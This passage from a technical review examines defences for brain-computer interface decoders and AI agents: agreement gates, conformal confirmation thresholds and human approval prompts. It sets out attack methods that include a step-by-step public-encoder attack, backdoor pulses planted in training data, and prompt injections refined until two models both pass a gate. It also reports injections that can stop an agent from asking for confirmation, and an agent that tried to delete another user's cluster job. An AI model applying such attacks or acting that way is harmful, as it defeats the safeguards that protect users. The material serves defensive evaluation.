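By this measure, all three hardened gates did worse than blocking commands at random. The pair with thresholds stopped 31% of attacks but lost 56% of its clean coverage, probably because the thresholds stop low-confidence commands, which include many genuine EEG commands. The attack, by contrast, keeps raising the decoders' confidence in the target for as long as the budget allows.

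Some of the lost coverage came from blocking decoding errors, which the user would have wanted blocked. A gate that looked up the true label had a coverage of 0.365, probably the share of cases in which the first decoder correctly output the target. The hardened pair blocked at least 40% of correct commands, even if every command it passed was correct. A gate that blocked 40% of commands at random would leave attack success at 0.60, below the pair's 0.693.

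The ensemble's 0.590 also makes it look more robust than it is, because the attack in that test was designed to fool the pair. When Tai fitted the attack to the ensemble, it succeeded 69.2% of the time, almost exactly the pair's rate. The extra decoders gave no measurable protection against an attacker who took them into account.

The thresholds were meant to block only about 12% of clean commands towards the target on the calibration data. The reported loss of coverage is much larger, so a builder who copies this method should measure coverage again on fresh data rather than rely on the setting.

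### Attackers with less access

The hardened gates look much better against weaker attackers. In a score-query attack, the attacker can't read the decoders' internal settings but can submit altered recordings and see the resulting scores. In a decision-only attack, the attacker sees only whether the system acted. In a band-limited attack, the attacker has full knowledge but changes only a restricted range of frequencies.

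| Attack | First decoder alone | Hardened pair with thresholds | Hardened ensemble with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, fitted to the ensemble | 0.998 | 0.685 | 0.692 |
| Full knowledge, band-limited | 0.832 | 0.135 | 0.137 |
| Scores only, 200 queries | 0.433 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Decisions only, 200 queries | 0.067 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

The decoder pair reduced the band-limited attack's success by 84%, well beyond the 56% that the pair's loss of coverage would explain. It reduced the score-query attack's success by 79%, also more than the random gate did. It did no better than the random gate against the decision-only attack, but that attack rarely succeeded anyway.

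The score-query figures include ordinary decoding errors. The first decoder was wrong on about a quarter of clean events in this setting, so well over half of its 43.3% figure might have occurred without an attack. Part of the hardened pair's advantage may therefore come from blocking doubtful commands in general. The decision-only row counts only errors that the attack caused. The limit of 200 queries is also low, since an attacker with unlimited access to a copy of the device could make many more.

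### Filters and small delays

EEG systems usually filter a recording before decoding it, so Tai also limited the attack to disturbances that might pass through such filters. This test used the unhardened decoders.

| Limit on the disturbance | Share of attacks that fooled both decoders |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Smoothed over 9 samples | 0.883 |
| Smoothed over 17 samples | 0.696 |
| Only frequencies of 8–30 Hz | 0.995 |
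| Smoothed over 9 samples and only 8–30 Hz | 0.156 |

Only the two limits combined came close to stopping the attack. The disturbance that remained was about a twentieth the size of the unrestricted one, so an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often. But some of the 15.6% may be natural error, because both decoders give the same wrong direction on about 13% of events in clean data. Unless the test excluded those events, the restricted attack may have achieved almost nothing.

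These results don't show what would happen if a builder added both filters to a product. The test restricted the attacker's disturbance and did not measure how well the decoders would read a user's commands through the filters. Adding a single filter after the unrestricted attack had little effect. Smoothing reduced the attack's success only to 92.6%, and a filter that kept 8–30 Hz did not reduce it.

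Timing mattered more. The attack fits its disturbance to one exact window of 512 samples, and Tai measured what happened when the disturbance arrived four or eight samples early or late:

| Disturbance | On time | 4 samples off | 8 samples off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.000 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.21–0.24 |
| Only 8–30 Hz | 0.995 | 0.01–0.02 | about 0.09 |
| Smoothed over 9 samples | 0.883 | 0.76 | 0.56–0.59 |

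A delay can put the peaks of a fast wave where the attacker needed troughs. The disturbance may then push the decoders away from the target, which would explain why the 8–30 Hz attack nearly disappeared. The same delay affects slower disturbances less. The preprint's discussion reports that small shifts reduce agreement on the target to between 1.4% and 25%, but in its detailed results the smoothed attack still succeeds in more than half of cases at a shift of eight samples.

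These disturbances were not designed to tolerate delay, so the sharp drops show that the original attack is fragile. They don't show that the decoders are robust, because an attacker who expects uncertain timing could search for a disturbance that works across many possible starting points. Shifting the recording by a random amount might be a useful defence, but evaluating it would require testing it against an attacker who knows about it and measuring clean coverage.

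### Attacking a private decoder through a public encoder

The attacks that beat the hardened gates required complete knowledge of the decoders, so a company can protect its decoders by keeping them private. That protection is weaker if the company builds them from public parts. Many recent EEG decoders start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many people's recordings. Its encoder turns a recording into a list of numbers that a smaller network can learn to classify. Developers often publish the encoder, and others adapt it for their own products.

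Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, an August 2026 preprint, tested whether someone could attack such a product using only the public encoder. The attacker never sees the private decoder and sends it no queries. The method needs a few labelled recordings of the same task, 20 per class in the main tests:

1. The attacker runs the labelled recordings through the public encoder and averages the results for each class. Each average serves as a prototype of what, for example, an imagined left-hand movement looks like to the encoder.
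2. Before averaging, the method rescales the encoder's output so that features that vary widely within a class don't dominate the comparison.
3. For the recording under attack, the method calculates which small change would make it look less like the correct prototype and more like the others.
4. The attacker adds that change, which is at most 0.1 standard deviations for each number, and the private decoder reads the result.

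Cong and colleagues measured the share of correct outputs that became wrong. When the developer of the private decoder had left the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple final layer, the attack made 59.85% of them wrong on average. When the developer had retrained the whole network, the figure was 27.51%. Random noise made 7.55% wrong across both groups. Keeping the finished decoder secret therefore didn't prevent the attack, although retraining the whole network roughly halved its success rate.

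Results varied widely around the averages. In one motor-imagery test with fully retrained decoders, the attack overturned 91% of correct outputs with the encoder LaBraM and 14% with CBraMod. Even when the attacker's example recordings came from a single person in a different dataset and were made on different equipment, the attack lowered balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) by an average of 16.7 percentage points.

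For an agreement gate, these figures are at most evidence about P(*A*). The attack was untargeted, so any wrong output counted as a success, and in a task with four commands, two decoders might both be wrong and still disagree. The seizure-detection task has only two possible outputs, so two decoders that are both wrong about the same input must agree. Averaged over that task's configurations, the attack overturned about 45% of correct outputs from decoders with an unchanged encoder and 13% from fully retrained ones.

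Cong and colleagues did not test two decoders together, but the limits on the joint rate, meaning how often an attack flips both, show why a shared encoder would be a concern. Suppose a gate for left/right commands uses two private decoders built on the same public encoder. If one disturbance flips each decoder on 60% of the cases that both normally get right, it must flip both on at least 20% of those cases. If it flips each on 28%, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 28%, but it would probably be towards the upper end because the disturbance exploits the encoder they share.

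A builder can avoid this particular overlap by choosing decoders that aren't built from the same encoder. The preprint doesn't show how well an attack made on one public encoder works on a decoder built from another, and the models it attacks differ from Tai's small networks, which were trained from scratch. Transfer is therefore worth measuring on the actual pair of decoders, by making disturbances with each available encoder and recording how often they fool both.

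### Disturbances prepared in advance

The public-encoder attack does not require knowledge of the private decoder, but it may come too late to work on a live recording. It needs the complete recording to calculate each disturbance, and the system may already have decoded the recording by then.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, addressed this problem for spellers, which let a person choose letters by looking at them while a screen flashes. They calculated one fixed disturbance for each letter from earlier recordings, so an attacker can add it from the start of a new recording without knowing what the recording will contain. On one type of speller, these disturbances forced the attacker's chosen letter more than 90% of the time on average. On the other type, they succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of the eight people tested, while the other two showed some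 resistance.

Those attacks used detailed knowledge of the decoder, had to start at the right moment, and ran on stored recordings. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes a more general version where the attacker computes a single disturbance offline and adds it continuously while the device records. The attacker would not need to inspect each recording, but would still need access to the recording equipment or its software.

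Tampering with the training data can make timing almost irrelevant. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes an attack that adds short, regular pulses to some training recordings, so that the decoder learns to link the pulses with one command. The same pulses later trigger that command, even if the attacker doesn't know when a recording starts. Two decoders trained on the same altered recordings could both learn the link, so P(*B* given *A*) might be close to 1 however different their architectures are.

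None of these experiments combines a private decoder, uncertain timing and a chosen command that two decoders must both output. Tai's rate of 1.000 is therefore best read as the result for an attacker with every advantage, not as a forecast for a deployed device. But the result is harder to dismiss as unrealistic because one attack has already removed the need for access to the decoder, and another the need to see the recording in advance.

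### The same measurement for language models

When the decoders are language models, a tester can estimate P(*B* given *A*) by collecting injections that fooled one model and trying them on another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents based on 13 models from 2025. The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. An attack usually had to produce one particular tool call, so if it worked on two models, their calls would generally match and pass an agreement gate.

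The results depended heavily on which model the attack had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

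P(*B* given *A*) could mislead a builder, because swapping the decoders changes it without changing which attacks fool both models. With Qwen3 VL first and Opus 4.5 second, it was 0 in the test, which makes the pair look excellent, but in the opposite order it was between 0.44 and 0.81, which makes the same pair look poor. The difference arises because the joint hit rate can't exceed the rate for the harder model, and only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded in the competition.

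On these figures, a weaker model checking Opus 4.5 would have stopped between 19% and 56% of the attacks that fooled Opus 4.5. That range may overstate the benefit. Some of the failures against the second model were probably due to chance, since many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally fooled. The attackers also had no reason to fool two models at once. Someone facing an agreement gate could develop the injection on the stronger model, test it on the weaker one, and revise it until both produced the same call.

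## Calibrating an independent confirmation signal

If two decoders share an input, an attacker who can alter it can often fool both with one change. A builder can defend against this by having the system record a second signal, at another time or with another device, and execute the command only if that signal also supports it. In Tai's pipeline, the second signal is another EEG window, scored by a third network called the confirmer.

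Suppose the first two decoders have both output "right". The confirmer reads the second window and gives "right" a score between 0 and 1. The gate executes the command if "right" is the confirmer's top choice and its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-accept rate (the share of unauthorised commands the gate lets through) but also blocks more of the user's own commands.

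The score alone is a poor guide for setting the threshold, because a network that gives "right" a score of 0.95 may be wrong far more often than one time in 20. Split-conformal calibration sets the threshold from the confirmer's scores on labelled recordings, so that the false-accept rate stays at or below a chosen target, α.

### Setting the threshold

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the general method, which puts an error bound on the output of any predictive model. Tai adapts it to the confirmer as follows:

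1. Divide the labelled recordings into a training set and a calibration set, and train the confirmer on the training set only.
2. Take one command, such as "right". Find every calibration window in which the person meant something else, and note the score that the confirmer gives "right" on each. These are the non-matching scores.
3. Sort the *n* non-matching scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
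4. Do the same for every other command, so that each has its own threshold.

With 99 non-matching scores and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 0.95 × 100 = 95. A new non-matching window brings the total to 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes it from the calibration windows, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It passes only if its score is above the threshold, in places 96 to 100, so its chance of passing is 5 in 100.

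This argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on how good the confirmer is. A confirmer that output random numbers would also keep false accepts to 5%, but it would accept no more than about 5% of the user's genuine commands. The bound is therefore useful only together with the clean acceptance rate.

The builder needs at least 1/α − 1 non-matching scores, so stricter targets need more data. A target of one false accept in 10,000 needs 9,999 scores. For α = 0.005, the minimum is 199 scores, which puts the threshold at position 0.995 × 200 = 199, the highest score. With 198 scores, the formula gives 198.005, which rounds up to 199, and there is no 199th score. *PINE* (2026), which uses the same rule to mark out the inputs on which a simplified model should match the original, treats the threshold as infinite in this case. A gate with that threshold rejects everything.

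*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) writes the same kind of rule as a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when *p* is at most α, and a confirmation gate would then open. Adding 1 to the numerator keeps *p* above zero, because a value of zero would imply more certainty than a finite calibration set can support. With 99 calibration scores, the smallest possible *p* is 0.01.

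The two forms differ when scores tie. Tai's gate accepts a score equal to the threshold, but the p-value rule rejects it. Suppose the confirmer's scores run so high that ten of the 99 non-matching ones round to exactly 1. The threshold is then 1, and Tai's gate would accept about 10% of new non-matching windows, twice the target. A builder can avoid this by requiring a score strictly above the threshold.

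### Where the proof uses its two assumptions

The guarantee needs new non-matching signals to resemble the calibration ones, and it needs the attacker to be unable to alter the confirmation signal.

The proof assumes that new non-matching windows resemble the calibration ones, so that a new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. This holds if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint probability. Scores from independent recordings made under the same conditions are exchangeable. If new non-matching windows tend to score higher than the calibration ones, they are more likely to rank near the top, and the 5% bound fails.

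The second assumption extends the bound from ordinary mistakes to attacks. The attacker may change the first window in any way, but the confirmer never reads it. The second window is still an ordinary non-matching window, so the argument about places in the order still applies, however strong the attack on the first signal is. When Tai increased the attacker's budget for the first window from 0.04 to 0.32 standard deviations, the false-accept rate stayed at exactly 0.0525. Tai points out that the setup guarantees this result, so it only checks that the software kept the disturbance out of the second window.

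An attacker who can't alter the second signal may still be able to choose when to attack. If the attacker can tell when the user's brain activity happens to look like "right", the second window is no longer a typical non-matching one. The user's behaviour can also make the window atypical. All of Tai's non-matching calibration windows come from people who were moving the other fist or imagining it, but a user who never issued the command might be resting when the system asks for confirmation.

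### A calibration set can be unlucky

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the builder might have collected. A real device has one set and one threshold, and its true false-accept rate may be higher or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the exact spread for scores without ties:

true false-accept rate ~ Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(*n* + 1)α⌋

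Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and Beta is a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(5, 95). Its mean is 5%, but the true rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and a 9% chance of being above 8%.

With the minimum of 199 scores for α = 0.005, the threshold depends on a single recording, the one with the highest score. The true rate then has a 37% chance of exceeding the target and a 14% chance of being more than double it. A builder who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.005 can still use the highest score as the threshold, but needs 598 scores. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives a general criterion for the size of the calibration set from the same kind of calculation.

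An unlucky threshold also stays in the device and applies to every later command, so the extra false accepts don't average out over time. This matters if an attacker can try repeatedly.

### How many genuine commands the gate accepts

Tai measured the trade-off with two confirmers. TinyEEGNetB, a small network from the same family as the first two decoders, had an accuracy of 79.6%. EEGNetV4, a published compact network for EEG, had an accuracy of 81.4%. Each false-accept rate covers 800 cases, 80 from each of ten training runs, in which the user's command differed from the attacker's target. The attack fooled both of the first decoders every time, so the false-accept rate here is also the attack's residual success rate.

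| Target α | TinyEEGNetB: false accepts | TinyEEGNetB: clean acceptance | EEGNetV4: false accepts | EEGNetV4: clean acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0.104 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.150 | 0.006 | 0.191 |
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.210 | 0.013 | 0.266 |
| 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.247 | 0.031 | 0.305 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.335 | 0.048 | 0.370 |
| 0.10 | 0.119 | 0.452 | 0.098 | 0.468 |

The confirmation gate does much better than blocking commands at random. At α = 0.05, TinyEEGNetB accepted 33.5% of genuine commands and 5.3% of unauthorised ones. A random gate that accepted 33.5% of genuine commands would also have accepted 33.5% of unauthorised ones. The hardened decoder pairs in Tai's other tests did worse than a random gate against an attacker with full knowledge.

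The gate still rejects a large share of the user's genuine commands. At α = 0.05, it rejects two of every three with TinyEEGNetB. With EEGNetV4, it accepts more genuine commands at every target, but only about one in ten at the strictest setting.

The measured false-accept rates mostly follow the targets. At α = 0.05, TinyEEGNetB let through 42 of 800 where the target allows 40, so Tai's statement that the rates are at or below α for every target up to 0.05 is slightly wrong. Chance easily explains a difference of two. It can also explain the rate of 0.119 at α = 0.10, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.098 to 0.143. A better confirmer improves clean acceptance but leaves the bound unchanged, although Tai describes EEGNetV4 as rescuing this case.

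Making the network bigger didn't raise clean acceptance. Tai tried four sizes of EEGNetV4, from 554 to 4,258 parameters, and at α = 0.05 clean acceptance stayed between 0.359 and 0.385, with the largest network lowest. Tai suspects that the roughly 480 training events were the limit. If so, collecting more recordings would help more than enlarging the same network.

### Two zeros that mean different things

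Tai's abstract reports a rate of 0.000 for confirmation twice, and only one of these is a measurement of a confirmer.

The measured false-accept rate of zero in the table is for TinyEEGNetB at α = 0.005. With 800 cases, the 95% upper limit is about 0.005, so the test is too small to show that the true rate is below the target. Tai also gives an interval of 0.000 to 0.000, calculated by resampling the 60 subjects. That interval is uninformative, because resampling data with no false accepts always gives a rate of zero.

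The abstract reports this zero alongside a clean acceptance rate of 0.150, but the correct rate is 0.060. The 0.150 rate is for α = 0.01, where three of the 800 attacks got through.

The other zero is for confirmation combined with the provenance check, against attacks that fool both decoders. It comes from the version of the gate that looks up the true label, which would score zero against any attack on the decoders. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the protection confirmation could give, not a measured result. The zeros for confirmation in Tai's comparison with hardened decoders come from the same kind of rule.

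### Calibrating on recordings the confirmer has already seen

Step 1 of the method keeps the training and calibration recordings apart. In an earlier experiment, Tai trained the confirmer on both. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on examples from its training, so the non-matching scores came out too low, and so did the threshold. The false-accept rate on the calibration recordings was about 0.047 for a target of 0.05, which looked correct. On new recordings it was far higher:

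| Target α | False accepts, calibration recordings used in training | False accepts, recordings kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.178 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.004 |

The preprint misstates this comparison in its discussion of the two methods. It gives the "leaky" rate at α = 0.05 as 0.0912, with a confidence interval of 0.073 to 0.113. In the earlier experiment's results, those figures are for α = 0.01, and the rate at α = 0.05 is 0.178. The overlap therefore raised false accepts at α = 0.05 to more than three times the rate with separate recordings, whereas the discussion's figure implies less than twice that rate.

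The overlap mainly made the target misleading, and it may not have made the gate worse. With a stated target of 0.01, the earlier gate let through 9.1% of attacks and accepted 45.8% of genuine commands. With separated recordings and a target of 0.10, the same type of confirmer let through 11.9% of attacks and accepted 45.2% of genuine commands. If Tai measured acceptance the same way both times, the two gates performed almost equally well, but the builder would have believed the earlier one was ten times stricter.

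### New people and new days

EEG signals vary between people and recording conditions, so the resemblance assumption is doubtful for a real product. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) tested conformal methods on two collections of clinical EEG. When the calibration and test patients differed, the conventional methods fell short of their guaranteed coverage. A modified method that calibrates on similar recordings improved coverage by up to 20%. The methods produced sets of possible labels rather than confirming commands, but both tasks rely on exchangeability.

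Tai's data can't show how large the problem is for a confirmation gate. All the pairs of command and confirmation windows come from recordings made on the same day, with no gap in which someone might take the headset off and put it back on slightly differently. Tai acknowledges this and says that use across days needs a separate field study. The calibration recordings probably come from the same people as the test recordings, since all 60 subjects appear in the test's confidence intervals. A company that calibrates on volunteers and ships the device to a stranger would be extrapolating much further, to someone whose recordings weren't used in calibration.

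Individual users may not get the promised protection even when the average false-accept rate is within the limit. If nine users have a false-accept rate of 2% and the tenth has 32%, the average is 5%. Calibrating separately for each user would address this, but at α = 0.005 it would require at least 199 non-matching recordings from every user for each command. One recording can serve several commands, since an imagined left-hand movement is non-matching for every command except "left".

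A builder can check the assumption before relying on it. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), a particle-physics paper, uses the fact that p-values for ordinary data should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a gate, the builder would record new non-matching windows from the intended user on a later day and calculate a p-value for each. Out of 400 independent windows, about 20 should have a p-value of 0.05 or less. A count of 15 or 25 would be unremarkable, but 40 would be strong evidence that the old threshold no longer fits. The check covers only the conditions of the new recordings, so it can't rule out later failures.

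### When the attacker reaches the confirmation signal

Tai tested the other assumption by letting the attacker alter the second window too, with the same budget of 0.08 standard deviations. All five rows use TinyEEGNetB and α = 0.05.

| Where the confirmation window came from | Did the attacker alter it? | False-accept rate | 95% interval, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same session | No | 0.053 | 0.037–0.069 |
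| Different person | No | 0.048 | 0.034–0.062 |
| Same person, different run on the same day | No | 0.040 | 0.027–0.055 |
| Same person, same session | Yes | 0.998 | 0.994–1.000 |
| Different person | Yes | 0.999 | 0.996–1.000 |

The results in the rows without an attack on the confirmation window are too close to tell apart. Taking the window from a different person tests whether the low false-accept rate depends on some link between two recordings of the same person, and apparently it doesn't. This is only a test, since users of a real product would confirm commands with their own brain signals.

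Once the attacker can alter the second window, the gate is almost useless. It stops about one or two attacks in 800 while still rejecting two thirds of the user's genuine commands. A gate that accepted a third of all commands at random would stop about 530 of the 800 attacks.

Tai also argues that no fixed bound can hold against this kind of access. Some genuine windows must score above the threshold, or the gate would never open. An attacker who can change a non-matching window enough can make it resemble one of these genuine windows. A large enough change can therefore get past any useful threshold, and in Tai's test 0.08 standard deviations was nearly always enough.

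A second signal isn't necessarily independent of the first just because it was recorded separately. Two EEG windows from one headset pass through the same electrodes, amplifier and software, even if they are recorded minutes apart. An attacker who has compromised the software that stores the first window can probably also alter the second, or replace it with an old recording of a genuine confirmation. A signal from separate hardware, such as a physical switch, would force the attacker to compromise another device.

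Some researchers try to preserve conformal guarantees when an attacker can alter the input. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attack the calibration data as well. They find that a suitable attack strength during calibration keeps coverage close to the target over a range of attack strengths at test time. In a confirmation gate, the builder would push every non-matching calibration window towards "right" and set the threshold from the resulting scores. This would probably fail with Tai's confirmer, because the altered windows score so high that few genuine ones would pass the new threshold.

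*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a guarantee that holds for every change to the input up to a fixed size. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input and measures how often the score stays above a cut-off. That share changes only gradually as the input changes, so a small disturbance can shift it only by a limited amount. A gate could use this by estimating the lowest result that the unaltered window could have given and accepting the command only if that result passes. On CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the method needs about 150 noisy copies of each image, while earlier methods needed around 10,000.

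For EEG, the size of the change is a harder obstacle than the amount of computation. Tai's budget allows only a small change to each number, but a window has 8,192 numbers. If the attacker changes each one by 0.08 standard deviations, the total distance (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 7.2. A useful guarantee over that distance would require adding noise to each number that is several times as large as the typical variation in the signal itself. The confirmer would then have little chance of recognising a genuine command.

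## Asking a person to confirm

A system can ask the user to approve an action instead of scoring a second brain signal. The user can refuse a payment because the amount looks wrong or because they never asked for one, and the builder doesn't need hundreds of calibration recordings. But this method sets no upper limit on how often users approve harmful actions. That rate depends on which actions trigger a request, what the user sees, how the answer reaches the system, and how many requests came before.

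### Which actions trigger a request

ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code, asks the user to confirm before it takes actions with outside effects, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Google says Chrome's browsing agent asks the user to confirm critical steps, which SecurityWeek lists. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have modes in which the user approves actions.

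| Agent | When it asks | What triggers the request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Before purchases, e-mails and similar actions | The agent's own training |
| Chrome's agent | Before opening banking or medical sites, using stored passwords, buying, paying or sending messages | Fixed rules and model-based checks |
| Claude Code, manual mode | Before running commands or changing files | Permission settings |
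| Codex, default mode | Before acting outside its sandbox, a restricted area for files and programs | The sandbox boundary |

The last column matters most under attack. ChatGPT agent has to ask for confirmation itself, so an injection that takes control of the agent might also stop it from asking. A sandbox boundary doesn't depend on the agent to ask.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent asked the user to confirm before 91.0% of the actions that called for it. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test wrongly scored many correct cases as failures. For critical actions, the agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

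These tests covered ordinary mistakes, not attacks. In separate tests without its surrounding defences, the model resisted 95% of irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, but only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data. The near-perfect confirmation rates therefore don't show how often the agent would still ask once it had begun following an attacker's instructions.

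Some models ask before acting even when no confirmation gate requires it. In *Learning to Inject*, a February 2026 preprint on automated attacks, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting. This interfered with their test, because the AgentDojo benchmark is designed for agents that act at once. They suggest that training models to ask before sensitive operations may be an effective defence. They report no success rate for it, and AgentDojo can't measure one because it has no user to answer the agent's questions.

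A builder can also decide when to ask for confirmation based on where an instruction came from. In simulations from *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), asking a person to confirm severe actions added nothing to a policy monitor that already blocked them. Asking when untrusted content had influenced a permitted action did reduce harm, though less so as the simulated reviewers tired.

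### Showing the actual call

If an attacker controls the agent, any summary that the agent writes for the user can describe a harmless action while a different one runs. The text in an approval request therefore has to come from the tool call, through software that the agent can't influence. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, a June 2026 preprint, calls this property consent integrity and gives four conditions for it:

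1. A trusted program outside the agent intercepts the action and builds the description from it.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, what the action will delete, and whether it runs code from the internet.
3. The description and the user's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover or answer.
4. The approval is valid only for the action that the user saw.

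Weng takes the idea from digital signatures and from hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency account. A hardware wallet shows the transaction on its own screen, so malware on the computer can't change what the owner reads. Showing the user what they are approving is harder with a coding agent. A payment has an amount and a recipient, but a shell command may be a line of encoded text that decodes itself, downloads a program and runs it. The trusted program has to work out what such a command does without relying on the agent.

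No program can do this for every command, so Weng sets a weaker goal. The software reports what it can establish and marks the rest as "uninspectable", a mark that also triggers a prompt to the user. It must never present an action as safe merely because it found nothing alarming. Weng's prototype analyses commands and binds approvals to them, but Weng assumes the interception and the protected channel rather than implementing them.

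Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. One lists 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools, and the other has 28,798 examples of normal use.

| Outcome | Misuse | Normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted the user | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Marked as uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype does worse than chance at choosing when to ask, because it interrupts normal commands more often than misuse. The comparison is harsh on the prototype, since the misuse collection consists of tricks with familiar tools and the normal collection gives rare tools as much weight as common ones. Still, from most prompts on normal commands, the user would learn only that the software couldn't explain the action. Nearly all uninspectable results on normal commands occurred because the tool wasn't on the prototype's list of trusted tools. Every misuse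 that passed without a prompt used a tool on that list, so a longer list would reduce interruptions but let more attacks through.

A faithful display can also be hard to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Showing the user the exact deletion command would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell them whose job it is. The display would be more useful if it included the job's owner and start time, which should come from trusted software and not from the agent.

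### Calls that change on the way

A command can change after the agent has issued it, even without an attacker. Several pieces of software pass the text from the agent to the program that carries out the command, and each may interpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks differently. Yang, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, an October 2026 preprint. Their main collection has 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows, from 261 working sessions by six developers at one company.

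Yang and colleagues measured ten agent programs, and all of them changed at least some calls. Claude Code's Bash tool, which runs shell commands, changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. Another kind of change removes quotation marks, so `console.log("test")`, which prints a word, arrives as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test`. Git Bash on Windows also cuts off a quoted argument after about 8,200 characters.

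A display built from the agent's tool call can be correct when the user reads it and wrong by the time the command runs. An approval check has the same weakness if it compares the approved text with the agent's call rather than with what the final program receives. Comparing the text at both ends isn't enough either, because commands written differently can mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of commands character by character and wrongly found a change in 15 of 35 pairs whose meaning was the same. A gate that did this would refuse many commands that the user had correctly approved.

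Yang and colleagues instead compare how the receiving program's parser reads each version. Their repair tool, INTACT, sends the command in a form that the intermediate software doesn't interpret, such as a file, and refuses the command if no such form exists. A builder could combine the two ideas by showing the user the command as the final program will read it, then delivering exactly that version. The high rates come from Windows and from calls chosen because they were at risk, so they don't apply to all tool calls. A simple structured call with an amount and an account number has fewer characters that software could misread.

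### The channel and the exact transaction

A spoken "yes" gives little protection if it comes through the microphone the attacker used to inject the command. Two EEG windows from one headset have the same weakness. Weng considers a separate device the strongest option and a plain terminal on a shared machine the weakest. A phone prompt works for many people, but someone who can't move may have to approve through a brain signal, which is subject to the limits of machine-scored confirmation.

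Some designs require the user to supervise the agent instead of answering a confirmation request. When ChatGPT agent uses its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as an e-mail or bank account, OpenAI's "watch mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI's help page lists watch mode alongside confirmations for high-impact actions. Watch mode can show that someone is present, but not that they understood the last step. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a similar rule in a study where participants supervised an agent's recorded actions, and letting the playback continue counted as approval. For a payment, a builder would do better to require a deliberate answer, since a user who doesn't object may have looked away.

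The approval also has to apply to one transaction. Otherwise, an attacker could obtain approval for a $12 payment and then change the amount to $1,200. In Weng's prototype, the trusted program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the action changes. Before execution, the program recomputes the hash and blocks the action if the two differ. It blocked all three substitutions in a small test, which shows only that the mechanism works as designed.

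A fingerprint doesn't stop someone from running the same approved payment twice. The approval therefore needs a number that the system accepts only once, and preferably an expiry time.

EU payment rules have required a similar link for online payments since 2019. Under the technical standards for strong customer authentication, the payment provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both and become invalid if either changes. An agent that obtained a code for $120 to the electricity company could not use it to send $120 to someone else.

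The link doesn't help if the details were wrong before the user approved them. In the earlier example of a forged bill, the payment request would correctly show the attacker's account number, and the code would be valid for that account.

Payment protocols for agents use digital signatures in a similar way. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised. If the user is present, they sign the exact purchase. If they want the agent to buy something later, they can sign conditions, such as a type of product and a maximum price.

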